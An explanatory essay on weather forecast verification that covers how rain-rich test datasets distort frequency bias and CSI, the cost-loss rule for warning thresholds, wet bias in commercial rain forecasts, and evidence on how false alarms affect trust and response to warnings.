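Frequency bias can be misleading if the test data contain more rain than the real climate. Heavy rain is rare, so developers often select rainy cases for training and testing. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, 2026) shows that this selection can make a model that forecasts light rain too often appear to forecast it too rarely.

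Selecting cases by outcome causes this distortion. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 20 of them. Someone building a rain-rich dataset keeps all the rainy days but only one in ten of the 80 dry days, or 8. It rained on 20 of the remaining 28 days, or 71%. The forecaster now appears to understate the risk badly, and would have scored better on these data by forecasting 71%.

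In general, if the dataset keeps every case with the event and a share k of the others, the best-scoring forecast for an event with true probability p is

p / (p + k(1−p)).

Metzl and colleagues credit the underlying result to Gneiting and Ranjan, who showed in 2011 that selecting cases by outcome favours forecasts shifted towards the selected outcomes. Selecting cases by information available beforehand doesn't introduce this bias. For example, if a calibrated forecast already accounts for the season and the hour, it will still rain on 20% of the summer afternoons given a 20% chance of rain.

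Applying the same selection to the 1,000 hypothetical cases removes nine tenths of the false alarms but leaves the hits and misses unchanged.

| Probability threshold | Bias, all cases | Bias, rain-rich data | CSI, all cases | CSI, rain-rich data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.333 | 0.411 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.367 | 0.654 |
| 0.1 | 3.92 | 1.24 | 0.236 | 0.725 |
| 0.01 | 9.80 | 1.88 | 0.102 | 0.532 |

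At a threshold of 30%, the forecaster really warns 67% too often but appears to warn 19% too rarely.

Metzl and colleagues tested this with a generative model that estimates radar images over Germany from satellite images, up to 30 minutes ahead. They trained one version on a rain-rich sample, in which completely dry image sequences had a 0.4% chance of being included and very wet ones were always included, and another on a random sample of the same size. They tested both versions on two sets of 122,644 sequences each from a later year, one rain-rich and one random. The table shows the frequency bias, using radar echoes of at least 10 dBZ to represent light rain and at least 38 dBZ to represent strong rain.

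| Training data | Event | Bias, random test set | Bias, rain-rich test set | Bias, rain-rich test set after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain-rich | 10 dBZ | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| Rain-rich | 38 dBZ | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Random | 10 dBZ | 1.38 | 0.59 | 1.37 |
| Random | 38 dBZ | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

Both versions over-forecast light rain on the random test set and appeared to under-forecast it on the rain-rich one. The choice of test set had a much larger effect than the choice of training set. The rain-rich test set also inflated CSI. For the version trained on rain-rich data, CSI for light rain was 0.198 on the random test set and 0.363 on the rain-rich one.

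In theory, the training data should have mattered more. An ideal generative model learns the probabilities in its training data, so one trained on rain-rich data would produce exactly the shifted forecasts that score well on a similar test set, and would look perfectly calibrated there. The real model fell well short of this. Training on rain-rich data accounted for about 30% of the excess light rain, but it also gave higher CSI at every intensity on both test sets, so Metzl and colleagues consider it a defensible choice. They trained each version only once, using one kind of model, so the size of the training effect is uncertain. The test-set effect appeared again when they ran the model over Italy.

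### Reweighting, and thresholds tuned on the wrong data

Metzl and colleagues corrected the scores by weighting each test case by one divided by its chance of inclusion, so a dry sequence with a 0.4% chance counted 250 times. The weighted scores from the rain-rich test set, shown in the last column of the table, almost exactly matched those from the random test set.

Reweighting works only if every case had a known, nonzero chance of inclusion. SEVIR does not meet this condition, because its creators selected storm events. The biases near 1 that Munim and colleagues report for CasCast and persistence were therefore measured on a collection of storms. On ordinary days, with far more chances for false alarms, the same systems might well over-forecast.

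Tuning a model on rain-rich data tends to make it predict too much rain. Metzl and colleagues showed this with the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the satellite images steer the generated radar image. On the rain-rich test set, raising it from 1 to 4 increased CSI for light rain from 0.363 to 0.495 and moved the bias from 0.69 to 0.94, so 4 looked clearly better. On the random test set, the same change raised the bias from 1.54 to 2.06 for light rain and from 0.69 to 6.47 for strong rain.

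CSI did little to reveal the problem even on the random test set, where it rose from 0.198 to 0.249 for light rain and from 0.017 to 0.031 for strong rain. A proper score, which is best on average when forecasters report the probabilities they believe, got worse with each increase in the scale.

Metzl and colleagues expect the same problem with probability thresholds, though they did not test any. The CSI rule shows how large the error can be. If the data retain only a share k of the non-events, adding a group of cases to the warnings raises CSI when the group's real odds of an event exceed k × CSI, instead of CSI. In the rain-rich version of the 1,000 cases, k is 0.1 and the best CSI is 0.725, so the break-even risk is 6.8% instead of 26.8%. A service that tuned its threshold on these data would choose 10% instead of 30%. In real use, it would issue 400 warnings instead of 170 for the 102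 events, and its false alarms would rise from 97 to 304.

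## The argument for warning of severe rain more often than it occurs

In April 1997 the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes the statistician Nate Silver's account of the flood. According to Silver, the service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that water would top the levees, but it published only the 49-foot figure because the forecasters feared the public would lose confidence in them if they admitted uncertainty.

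If a missed flood costs far more than a needless precaution, a service should warn even when a flood is unlikely. Most of its warnings will then be false alarms, and it will usually issue more warnings than there are floods. In one case, levees had a 35% risk of failing, which was ample reason to add sandbags because the clean-up cost billions of dollars. Bouttier and Marchal make the same argument about extreme rain, for which protection can cost much less than being caught unprepared.

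### The cost-loss rule

The cost-loss model turns this argument into a threshold. Suppose a user can pay a cost C for protection that prevents a loss L. If the probability of the event is p, protecting costs C whether or not the event happens, while not protecting costs pL on average. Protection is cheaper on average if C is less than pL, or

p > C/L.

A shopkeeper who pays $100 to put up flood barriers that prevent $2,000 of damage should put them up whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. The calculation includes only the damage that the barriers prevent, so if they prevented just $1,000 of that $2,000, the threshold would be 10%.

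The rule can also be written in terms of the two kinds of error. A false alarm wastes C. A miss costs L when a hit would have cost C, so the error costs L − C. For the shopkeeper these amounts are $100 and $1,900, so a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm. In general, if a miss is k times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+k).

The shopkeeper's 5% threshold does not depend on the forecaster's skill, unlike the threshold that maximises CSI. Two services with calibrated probabilities should both tell the shopkeeper to act at 5%, even if only one of them is skilful.

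### What each threshold costs in the 1,000 cases

The table of 1,000 hypothetical cases shows how much the threshold matters to users like the shopkeeper. In this table, each false alarm means a loss of 1 unit and each miss means a loss of 19.

| Probability threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost | Frequency bias | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 59 | 1,148 | 0.69 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 29 | 648 | 1.67 | 0.367 |
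| 0.1 | 304 | 6 | 418 | 3.92 | 0.236 |
| 0.01 | 898 | 0 | 898 | 9.80 | 0.102 |

The totals leave out the 102 units that users would spend on protection even with perfect forecasts. Never warning would cost 1,938.

The cheapest policy is to warn at a threshold of 10%. This gives the same warnings as the rule's 5% threshold because no case has a probability between 1% and 10%. The policy produces almost four warnings for every event, and about three quarters of the warnings are false alarms. Its CSI is 36% below the best attainable.

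Choosing the threshold with the best CSI would cost these users 648 units, or 55% more than necessary. Because they can protect themselves so cheaply, cutting the number of warnings to exactly 102, which makes the frequency bias 1, would cost them even more, about 988 units.

Even they can receive too many warnings. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% prevents the last six misses, which saves 114 units, but it adds 594 false alarms.

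### Why rarer events do not always call for over-warning

As with CSI, a low threshold does not guarantee a bias above 1. Users are better off with warnings than without them only if the losses avoided, L for each hit, exceed the money spent on protection, C for each warning. The success ratio must therefore be higher than C/L. Since frequency bias is the hit rate divided by the success ratio, it follows that

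frequency bias < hit rate / (C/L).

With a hit rate of 0.5 and a cost-loss ratio of 5%, the limit is 10, so a service can warn almost 10 times as often as the event occurs and still save money on average. But Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, notes that the hit rate typically falls towards zero as events become more extreme. The cost-loss ratio cannot also fall to zero, because losses have an upper bound. For the rarest events the limit therefore drops below 1, and a service has to warn much less often than the event occurs to save money on average.

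In his worked example, a hazard such as a freeze occurs on one day in 30, and users have a cost-loss ratio of 10%. At every threshold, the odds of a warning are ten times as high on days with the hazard as on days without it. The next table also applies his formulas to rarer hazards, with the same cost-loss ratio and odds ratio.

| Base rate | Highest probability the system can give | Frequency bias at the lowest expected cost |
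|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 26% | 2.9 |
| 1 in 60 | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 80 | 11% | 0.7 |
| 1 in 91 or rarer | 10% or less | 0 |

These users should act only when the risk is above 10%. As the event becomes rarer, fewer forecasts reach that level, and eventually none do. The users would then do best to ignore the forecasts.

More severe rain may also do more damage, which would lower the cost-loss ratio and justify warning at smaller risks. Stephenson notes that the ratio could move either way, because more extreme events tend to affect a smaller area. A service can use the ratio to decide how large a risk warrants a warning. The number of warnings this produces, and hence the frequency bias, depends on the forecasts.

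### Users who cannot afford a very bad month

The cost-loss rule minimises the average cost, but some users care more about avoiding ruin. Stephenson therefore also calculates how much the total loss over a month varies. Warnings reduce this variation because they replace an occasional large loss with frequent small costs. A user who protects every day pays a large but fixed amount each month.

In his example, with a base rate of one in 30, the average monthly loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08. The loss that users exceed in only 1% of months is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.23. By his formulas, moving from the first rate to the second raises the frequency bias from 2.9 to about 7.4 and lowers the probability threshold from 10% to about 3.5%.

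If an unprotected event costs 1 unit, this extra safety raises the average monthly loss from 0.81 to 0.99, almost as much as the 1.00 that users would lose by never protecting themselves. It lowers the loss exceeded in 1% of months from roughly 2.5 to 2.25. A small business that could not survive the larger of these losses might accept that trade, but a large company or a government that can absorb it has little reason to.

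Stephenson assumes that events are independent. Real hazards often come in clusters, which makes very bad months more likely and strengthens the case for a lower threshold.

### Three ways to warn more often

Suppose there is a 10% chance of more than 30 mm of rain, and the most likely amount is 15 mm. A service that wants people to prepare could do any of the following:

- state the 10% chance honestly and issue a warning because 10% is above its threshold;
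- state a 40% chance, so that more people take notice;
- forecast 35 mm of rain.

People often call all these practices "erring on the side of caution", and all of them increase the number of warnings. The cost-loss argument supports only the low threshold, applied to probabilities that haven't been inflated. The rule compares the actual risk with C/L, and a user who receives an inflated probability cannot make that comparison. Grand Forks needed to know about the 35% risk. A forecast of 53 feet might have saved the city that time, but such forecasts would have misled people in other years who read them as the most likely level.

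Inflated rainfall forecasts create a similar problem for anyone who uses them in calculations. A reservoir operator who releases water to make room for 35 mm of rain, and then gets 15 mm, has lost water that may be needed in summer.

Correcting a model that produces too little rain is different from warning of severe rain more often than it occurs. In *How rare, how risky?*, Keune, Barnard and Wetterhall (2025) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts write that weather forecasts tend to severely underestimate extreme rain. They propose forecasting how rare the rain will be instead of relying on the amount, and they express rarity as a return period, the average time between events at least as large.

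Forecasters can judge a forecast amount against the model's own record, as in the rank-based rescaling of radar forecasts. A forecast of 60 mm may then signal a once-in-20-years event, even if real rain that rare exceeds 90 mm. Keune and colleagues propose turning these return periods into three levels of warning: prepare, watch and act. They do not yet report how many false alarms this would cause.

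### How common is wet bias?

The best-known example of inflated probabilities is The Weather Channel, an American television network and website. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 169,163 of its forecasts for 42 American cities between November 2004 and January 2006. It rained on only 5.5% of the 4,930 occasions when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day. Forecasts of 30% were also too high, but those between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

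Part of the same-day gap may come from how Bickel and Kim scored the forecasts. They collected the same-day forecasts late in the morning and counted only rain that fell afterward, which left some cities with fewer than the usual 12 hours. But the next-day forecasts, scored over all 12 hours, were also too wet on average.

A much larger study of the following years found different results. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined nearly 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The table compares average stated probabilities with how often it rained.

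| Forecasts | Average stated chance of rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, same day, 2004–06 | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Weather Channel, one day ahead, 2004–06 | 24.5% | 21.2% |
| Weather Channel, one day ahead, October–March, 2008–10 | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Weather Channel, one day ahead, April–September, 2008–10 | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Weather Channel, three days ahead, October–March, 2008–10 | 19.6% | 21.6% |
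| National Weather Service, one day ahead, October–March, 2008–10 | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, one day ahead, April–September, 2008–10 | 18.9% | 22.0% |

The channel's wet bias had nearly disappeared in the warm months, and its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too dry. The National Weather Service's forecasts were too dry throughout, partly because its website generally left out probabilities below 20% and Bickel and colleagues counted those blanks as 0%, as they expected most readers would.

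*TWC West* (2011), a table by the same researchers, shows that when The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain in the western United States, it rained 16% of the time over all lead times. The famous finding that it rained 5% of the time when the forecast was 20% therefore describes one company's same-day forecasts in the mid-2000s.

There is less evidence on local television forecasts. Silver cites a study of Kansas City forecasters in which it did not rain a third of the time when they gave a 100% chance of rain. This may be the home project that The World's *bad weather* (2013) describes, in which a fifth-grader in northwest Missouri and her father recorded the 10 p.m. forecasts on every local network for seven months.

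Media forecasts in Oklahoma City had the opposite problem. In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) checked about a year of forecasts from two local sources that gave a percentage chance of rain for each of the next seven days. Both sources underestimated the chance of rain on average, and it rained on about 12% of the days for which they had forecast a 0% chance. It rained more often when one source forecast a 0% chance seven days ahead than when it forecast 20%.

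### Did forecasters do it on purpose?

Silver treats wet bias as a deliberate response to viewers, who forgive a forecast of rain when the day turns out fine but resent unpredicted rain. He quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, as saying that with unbiased rain forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". Sharp (2012), in *tut tut tut looks like rain*, reproduces another passage in which Silver calls the practice perhaps the worst-kept secret in the business.

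Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities. A computer program then made the smallest change to the probabilities that would fit the new description. The program counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent, which would explain why the errors were concentrated at low probabilities.

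The software may have created the bias, and the company may have seen little reason to remove it. Rose's remark shows that he thought a wet bias was good for business, but not that anyone decided to raise 5% forecasts to 20%.

The channel did deliberately avoid forecasting a 50% chance of rain because, according to Bickel and colleagues, it believed people would take this to mean that the forecaster had no idea. In the earlier data, its forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Yet a 50% forecast would have been very informative, since it is more than twice the usual frequency of rain.

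### Who pays for inflated probabilities

Suppose a painter would lose $1,000 if rain ruined a job and can cover the work for $100. Covering it is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 10%. Now suppose the forecast probability is 20% but the real risk is 5%. Over 100 such days, a painter who relies on the forecast spends $10,000 on covering the work, twice the expected loss of about $5,000 from leaving it uncovered.

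Reporting a 5% chance of rain as 20% makes no difference to someone who would act at 2%, or to someone who would act only at 40%. It harms people whose thresholds are between 5% and 20%. Reporting 5% would serve all of them, including the person who acts at 2%, who would still take an umbrella.

Curry defends the bias by arguing that carrying an umbrella unnecessarily is "no big deal", while getting caught without one hurts. This is a good reason for people to carry umbrellas even when the probability of rain is low, but not for the forecaster to state a higher probability, because painters, farmers and event organisers use the same number.

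Another defence is that users learn to discount the forecasts. Experienced users could do this without harm if a stated 20% always meant 5%, but The Weather Channel's bias was not that stable. In the 2004–06 data, its same-day forecasts were too high by an average of 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points from October to March. The bias also varied with lead time and had changed by 2008. Bickel and colleagues doubt that many users would know how to adjust the numbers.

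Discounting also fails if forecasters give the same inflated number to days with different risks. If a service forecasts 20% both on days with a 5% risk and on days with a 20% risk, users cannot distinguish those days by correcting the number. The forecasts have lost some discrimination as well as calibration.

Viewers probably complain only about missed rain, but complaints are a poor measure of costs. The painter who covers a wall on a dry day has still spent $100, even if they never think of blaming the forecaster. If people read 10% as "it will stay dry", a service can address that by giving an honest 10% and saying plainly that showers are possible.

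### Severity and the likelihood forecasters state

Forecasters may inflate probabilities for severe events without meaning to. British psychologists tested this with forecasters and other weather professionals from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. Participants read descriptions of possible impacts, each with a numerical probability, and placed a warning on a grid with likelihood in the rows and severity in the columns. Because the grid showed severity separately, they didn't need to raise the likelihood to convey that an impact would be serious.

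In the main experiment, with 213 participants, people rated severe impacts as more likely than minor ones with the same stated chance. The effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. In a pilot with 150 participants, it had appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In every country, though, participants gave higher likelihoods to the impacts they themselves rated as more severe.

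The participants also translated warnings on the grid back into percentages. On average, they gave a higher percentage to a warning of severe impacts than to a warning of minor ones with the same likelihood rating. Severity could therefore raise the perceived probability twice, once when a forecaster writes the warning and again when someone reads it.

Few participants endorsed the practice when asked about it directly. In each country, between 17% and 32% preferred a grid that raised the likelihood for a severe impact to one that did not. Participants' answers about their own habits did not predict what they had done in the experiment.

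The scenarios were hypothetical, and the stated chances were ranges such as 20–40%, so choosing the right row took some judgement. The experiment also cannot show whether forecasters overestimate the probability of severe events in their daily work. The psychologists think perfectly calibrated probabilities would be best, because different people act at different thresholds. They add that when forecasters are unsure of the probability, it can be rational to lean towards the less serious error. A forecaster could do that more openly by giving a range, such as 10–30%, and basing the warning on the upper end.

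### What warning offices do

In practice, weather services over-warn of severe weather. Bouttier and Marchal report about six false alarms per miss at Météo-France around 2020. They cite a 2013 study that found three to five per miss at the US Storm Prediction Center, which forecasts severe thunderstorms and tornadoes.

Any ratio above 1 means a frequency bias above 1. With m false alarms per miss and a hit rate of H,

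frequency bias = H + m(1 − H).

With six false alarms per miss, the frequency bias is 3.5 if the service warns of half of the events, but 2 if it warns of 80% of them.

As in the French heavy-rain forecasts, this ratio of false alarms to misses need not match the weight given to a miss. In the 1,000 cases, a forecaster who issued warnings in order from the highest probability down would reach six false alarms per miss after warning in about 51 of the 230 cases with a 10% chance of severe rain. A forecaster willing to stop there must consider a 10% risk just about worth a warning, which makes a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm rather than six.

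Few services publish the weights behind their warnings. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, examines the UK Met Office's system, which sets the colour of a warning from a grid of likelihood and impact. A high likelihood of low-impact weather gets a yellow warning, while a low likelihood of high-impact weather gets the more serious amber. If both apply, its automated guidance suggests amber. The system therefore warns of severe weather at lower probabilities but still shows the likelihood separately.

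Economou and colleagues object that the grid is not based on stated losses, so nobody can check whether its thresholds suit the people it serves. They propose listing the loss for every combination of warning and weather, multiplying each loss by the probability of that weather, adding the results for each warning, and issuing the warning with the lowest total. With only two warnings and two outcomes, this is the cost-loss rule. They tested the method on rainfall in Devon, using separate loss tables for a householder and a forecaster, and got different warnings from the Met Office's.

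### Users with different costs

A public warning has to serve people for whom errors have very different costs. The next table shows the total cost of errors in the 1,000 cases for three users, in units of each user's false alarm cost.

| Cost-loss ratio | No warnings | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,938 | 1,148 | 648 | 418 |
| 20% | 408 | 263 | 213 | 328 |
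| 40% | 153 | 116 | 141 | 313 |

The best threshold for the first user is the worst of the three for the others. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 40% would pay twice as much by acting on every warning as by ignoring them all. At a threshold of 10%, only 24% of the warnings are followed by the event, so anyone with a cost-loss ratio above 24% would do better to ignore them.

No single threshold suits every user. If the service publishes its best probability estimates alongside its warnings, each user can apply their own threshold. If it ties scores and warning levels to a stated cost ratio, people can at least see whose costs it has in mind.

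The argument is weakest when protection is expensive. Moving a car to higher ground takes little effort, so a small risk is enough to justify it. Evacuating a district closes businesses, takes up roads and rescue crews, and can endanger hospital patients. If an evacuation costs 40% as much as the harm it would prevent, the authorities should order it only when the risk is above 40%. That harm excludes damage to buildings, which flood whether or not people leave.

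Even a measure as expensive as evacuation may be worthwhile at a low probability of flooding if a flood could kill many people who would otherwise stay. The expense of protection therefore matters only relative to the loss it prevents. False alarms may do harm that the simple model omits, if they make people less willing to respond to the next warning.

A service can warn in stages instead of applying one threshold to all these decisions. A 10% risk of flooding might justify a message to clear drains and move cars, and a 40% risk might justify an order to leave.

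## What repeated false alarms do to trust and response

The main objection to over-warning is that people who have prepared for several storms that never came may ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. If it is real, a false alarm does more harm than the wasted precaution alone, and a service should wait for a higher probability before it warns.

Take the shopkeeper who can spend $100 on flood barriers to prevent $2,000 of damage, and who should therefore act at a 5% risk. Suppose each false alarm raises the chance that they ignore the warning before the next flood by five percentage points. Ignoring that warning would cost them $1,900, so each false alarm does a further $95 of harm on average. If F is this extra harm, a warning costs C + (1−p)F on average and no warning costs pL. Warning is cheaper if

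p > (C + F)/(L + F).

With F at $95, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.3%. A service can easily find out the price of barriers, but it can learn F only from how people respond to warnings.

### A model of imperfect compliance

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. It prices a response at $60, for six villagers who each lose an hour's work, and a wolf attack at $600, for three sheep. Under the rule, the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his shouts might then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three.

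In the model, people act on a warning with probability q, the compliance rate. Raising the probability threshold t reduces the false alarm ratio, so q rises with t. The simplest version assumes that all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common and that q equals t. The service then warns in a share 1−t of cases, and the average risk in those cases is (1+t)/2. If c is the cost-loss ratio, the average saving per case, as a fraction of the loss L, is

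t × (1−t) × ((1+t)/2 − c).

When protection costs almost nothing (c close to zero), the saving is highest at a threshold of t = 1/√3, or about 58%. With full compliance, the best threshold would be close to zero.

The UK Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather at the time, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it. Their fuller version of the model makes this less convincing. It allows high probabilities to be rare, as they are for severe weather, and sets compliance at t^λ, where a larger λ means less tolerance of false alarms. For rare events, a 60% threshold implies a λ of perhaps more than 3. For users that intolerant, raising the threshold from the cost-loss ratio to 60% saves less than 5%, because so few forecasts reach 60%.

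Raising the warning threshold helps most when users are only mildly put off by false alarms and high probabilities are common. With a λ of 0.2 and a cost-loss ratio of 1%, raising the threshold from 1% to 30% increases compliance from 40% to 79% and cuts the average cost by more than half.

The next table applies the same compliance formula to the 1,000 hypothetical cases, for users with the shopkeeper's costs. Acting on a false alarm costs 1 unit, and being unprepared for an event costs 19.

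| Probability threshold | False alarm ratio | Cost, full compliance | Cost, λ = 0.2 | Cost, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 1,148 | 1,250 | 1,543 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 648 | 924 | 1,551 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 418 | 979 | 1,786 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 898 | 1,524 | 1,928 |

The best threshold rises from 10% with full compliance to 30% when people are mildly intolerant of false alarms and 50% when they are strongly intolerant. Raising it from 10% to 30% would lower the false alarm ratio from 76% to 57%. Whatever the formula for compliance, the change is worthwhile only if it makes people at least 18% more likely to act on a warning, for example if 71% of them act instead of 60%. Roulston and Smith assumed their compliance curves rather than measuring them, so the case for a higher threshold depends on whether real people respond that strongly.

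### Casualties where false alarms are common

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from American tornado records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the local false alarm ratio raises expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They also found that false alarms and warning lead times affected casualties about equally, which suggests that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to get more detections, or the reverse.

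Casualty records count the deaths and injuries that warnings are meant to prevent, and they cover thousands of real events. But they do not show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Simmons and Sutter controlled for differences such as tornado strength, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the records leave out.

Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, examined 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods in Japan. Municipalities with higher false alarm ratios had more deaths, more injuries and greater property losses. The estimated probability of a positive association was above 99% for each of these outcomes.

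Those probabilities overstate the evidence. Kotani and colleagues had false alarm ratios only for whole prefectures, so their 127 municipalities share four values. Any other difference between the four prefectures, such as steeper hillsides, could produce the same pattern. The ratios also come from the 2018 floods, so the researchers had to assume that earlier warnings had performed similarly. Municipalities with more missed floods had fewer injuries, which may mean that past surprises had made residents more careful, or may be another sign that other differences are affecting the comparison.

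### What people believe about false alarms

Most people do not know roughly how common false alarms are, though one might expect them to if false alarms make people ignore warnings. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern US states in the summer of 2016 and matched their answers to their counties' warning records. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the frequency of tornado false alarms in their area at 39 on average. The false alarm ratio in their counties averaged 87% to 88%, and its correlation with their answers was almost zero.

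There are several likely reasons for the gap:

- The scale ran from "never" to "certainly", so an answer of 39 does not necessarily mean that 39% of warnings are false.
- The average county had received only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, which is too few for residents to learn a ratio from experience.
- Officials count a warning as false if the tornado touched down outside the warned area or if nobody could confirm it. A resident whose fence blew down in the same storm may well think that the warning was right.

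People also mean different things by "false alarm." In a telephone survey, Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people in counties with recent tornado warnings what the term meant. About 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted, 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and 8.5% did not seem to know.

The two surveys' findings on behaviour conflict. Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, even though the ratio did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. Lim and colleagues found no significant link between the county ratio and action, but people in their survey who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each point on the scale. This may be because people who take shelter remember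 the times no tornado came, while people who ignore warnings have less reason to notice.

Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific warning within a few weeks of it, which makes respondents' reports of their behaviour more reliable, but only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part. Surveys of this kind record what people believe and what they recall doing, but cannot easily establish which caused the other.

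Respondents' predictions about themselves are even harder to interpret. After a false alarm, 58% of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of them. When they learned that a warning was false, their most common emotions included relief and gratitude. Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning should issue it.

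### An experiment with different false alarm ratios

An experiment can vary the false alarm ratio while holding everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid gave advice based on a different threshold for each group. The analysis covered 354 students, including some who received no advice.

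The table shows the groups that received advice without a stated probability. Compliance is how often students' decisions matched the advice relative to how often they would have matched it anyway, so 1.00 means the advice had no effect.

| Aid advised salting at | False alarm ratio | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 1.05 | $1,084 |
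| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 1.11 | $1,050 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 1.10 | $1,033 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 0.99 | $1,042 |

Across all the groups, very high and very low false alarm ratios led to worse decisions. Raising the threshold slightly, from 20% to 30%, had no significant effect on trust, compliance or cost. At 40%, the aid advised against salting on many nights when salting was worthwhile, and students ignored that advice too.

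This is good evidence that small reductions in false alarms do little to increase compliance, at least over a single session. It is weaker evidence about large reductions, because the ratios ranged only from 53% to 68%. The students also risked a small cash prize rather than their homes, and the effects of false alarms may take years to build up.

### Misses also cost trust

A higher threshold produces more misses, which can also damage trust. According to Kotani and colleagues, a 2015 online survey by Ripberger and colleagues found that Americans who thought false alarms or misses were common trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less willing to act on future warnings.

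If each miss does M of extra harm in this way, the condition for warning becomes

p > (C + F)/(L + F + M).

For the shopkeeper, the two effects cancel out when a miss damages trust 19 times as much as a false alarm does. If a miss does less damage than that, the best threshold is still above 5%.

The public seems to dislike misses more than false alarms. Sauter and Wapler (2026, *Which forecast errors matter most?*) collected 1,424 votes from visitors to open days at the German weather service in 2024 and 2025. Visitors read short stories about leisure plans and a faulty forecast and graded the forecast from 1 (excellent) to 6 (insufficient).

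| What the forecast got wrong | Average grade, perceived false alarm | Average grade, perceived miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Timing | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| Intensity | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Whether the rain would have breaks | 3.46 | 4.35 |

Perceived misses received an average grade of 3.85 and perceived false alarms 3.36. The preference is consistent but modest, and visitors to a weather service are not typical of the public. The grades also apply to single errors, and people who forgive one false alarm may be less forgiving after several.

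### When the United States issued fewer tornado warnings

American tornado warnings show that trying to reduce false alarms can lead a service to miss more storms and give shorter notice. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that Harold Brooks, a scientist at the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, cites this finding as a key reason for a new emphasis on reducing false alarms.

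Brooks and Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, date the change in warning performance to 2012. Forecasters issued a warning before touchdown for 70% of tornadoes in 2011, but only 50% in 2016. When they warned in advance, they gave an average of 15.6 minutes' notice from 2012 to 2016, compared with 18.8 minutes over the previous 26 years. The tornadoes themselves had not changed enough to explain this, and Brooks and Correia attribute it to shorter warning durations and an apparent shift in priorities.

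According to official figures in The Christian Science Monitor, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, and the hit rate fell from 75% to 58%. These figures count some warnings issued after touchdown as hits. The other values in this table are calculated from these figures and are approximate because one warning can cover several tornadoes.

| For every 100 tornadoes | 2011 | 2015 |
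|---|---|---|
| Hits | 75 | 58 |
| Misses | 25 | 42 |
| False alarms | 203 | 135 |
| Frequency bias | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| CSI | 0.25 | 0.25 |

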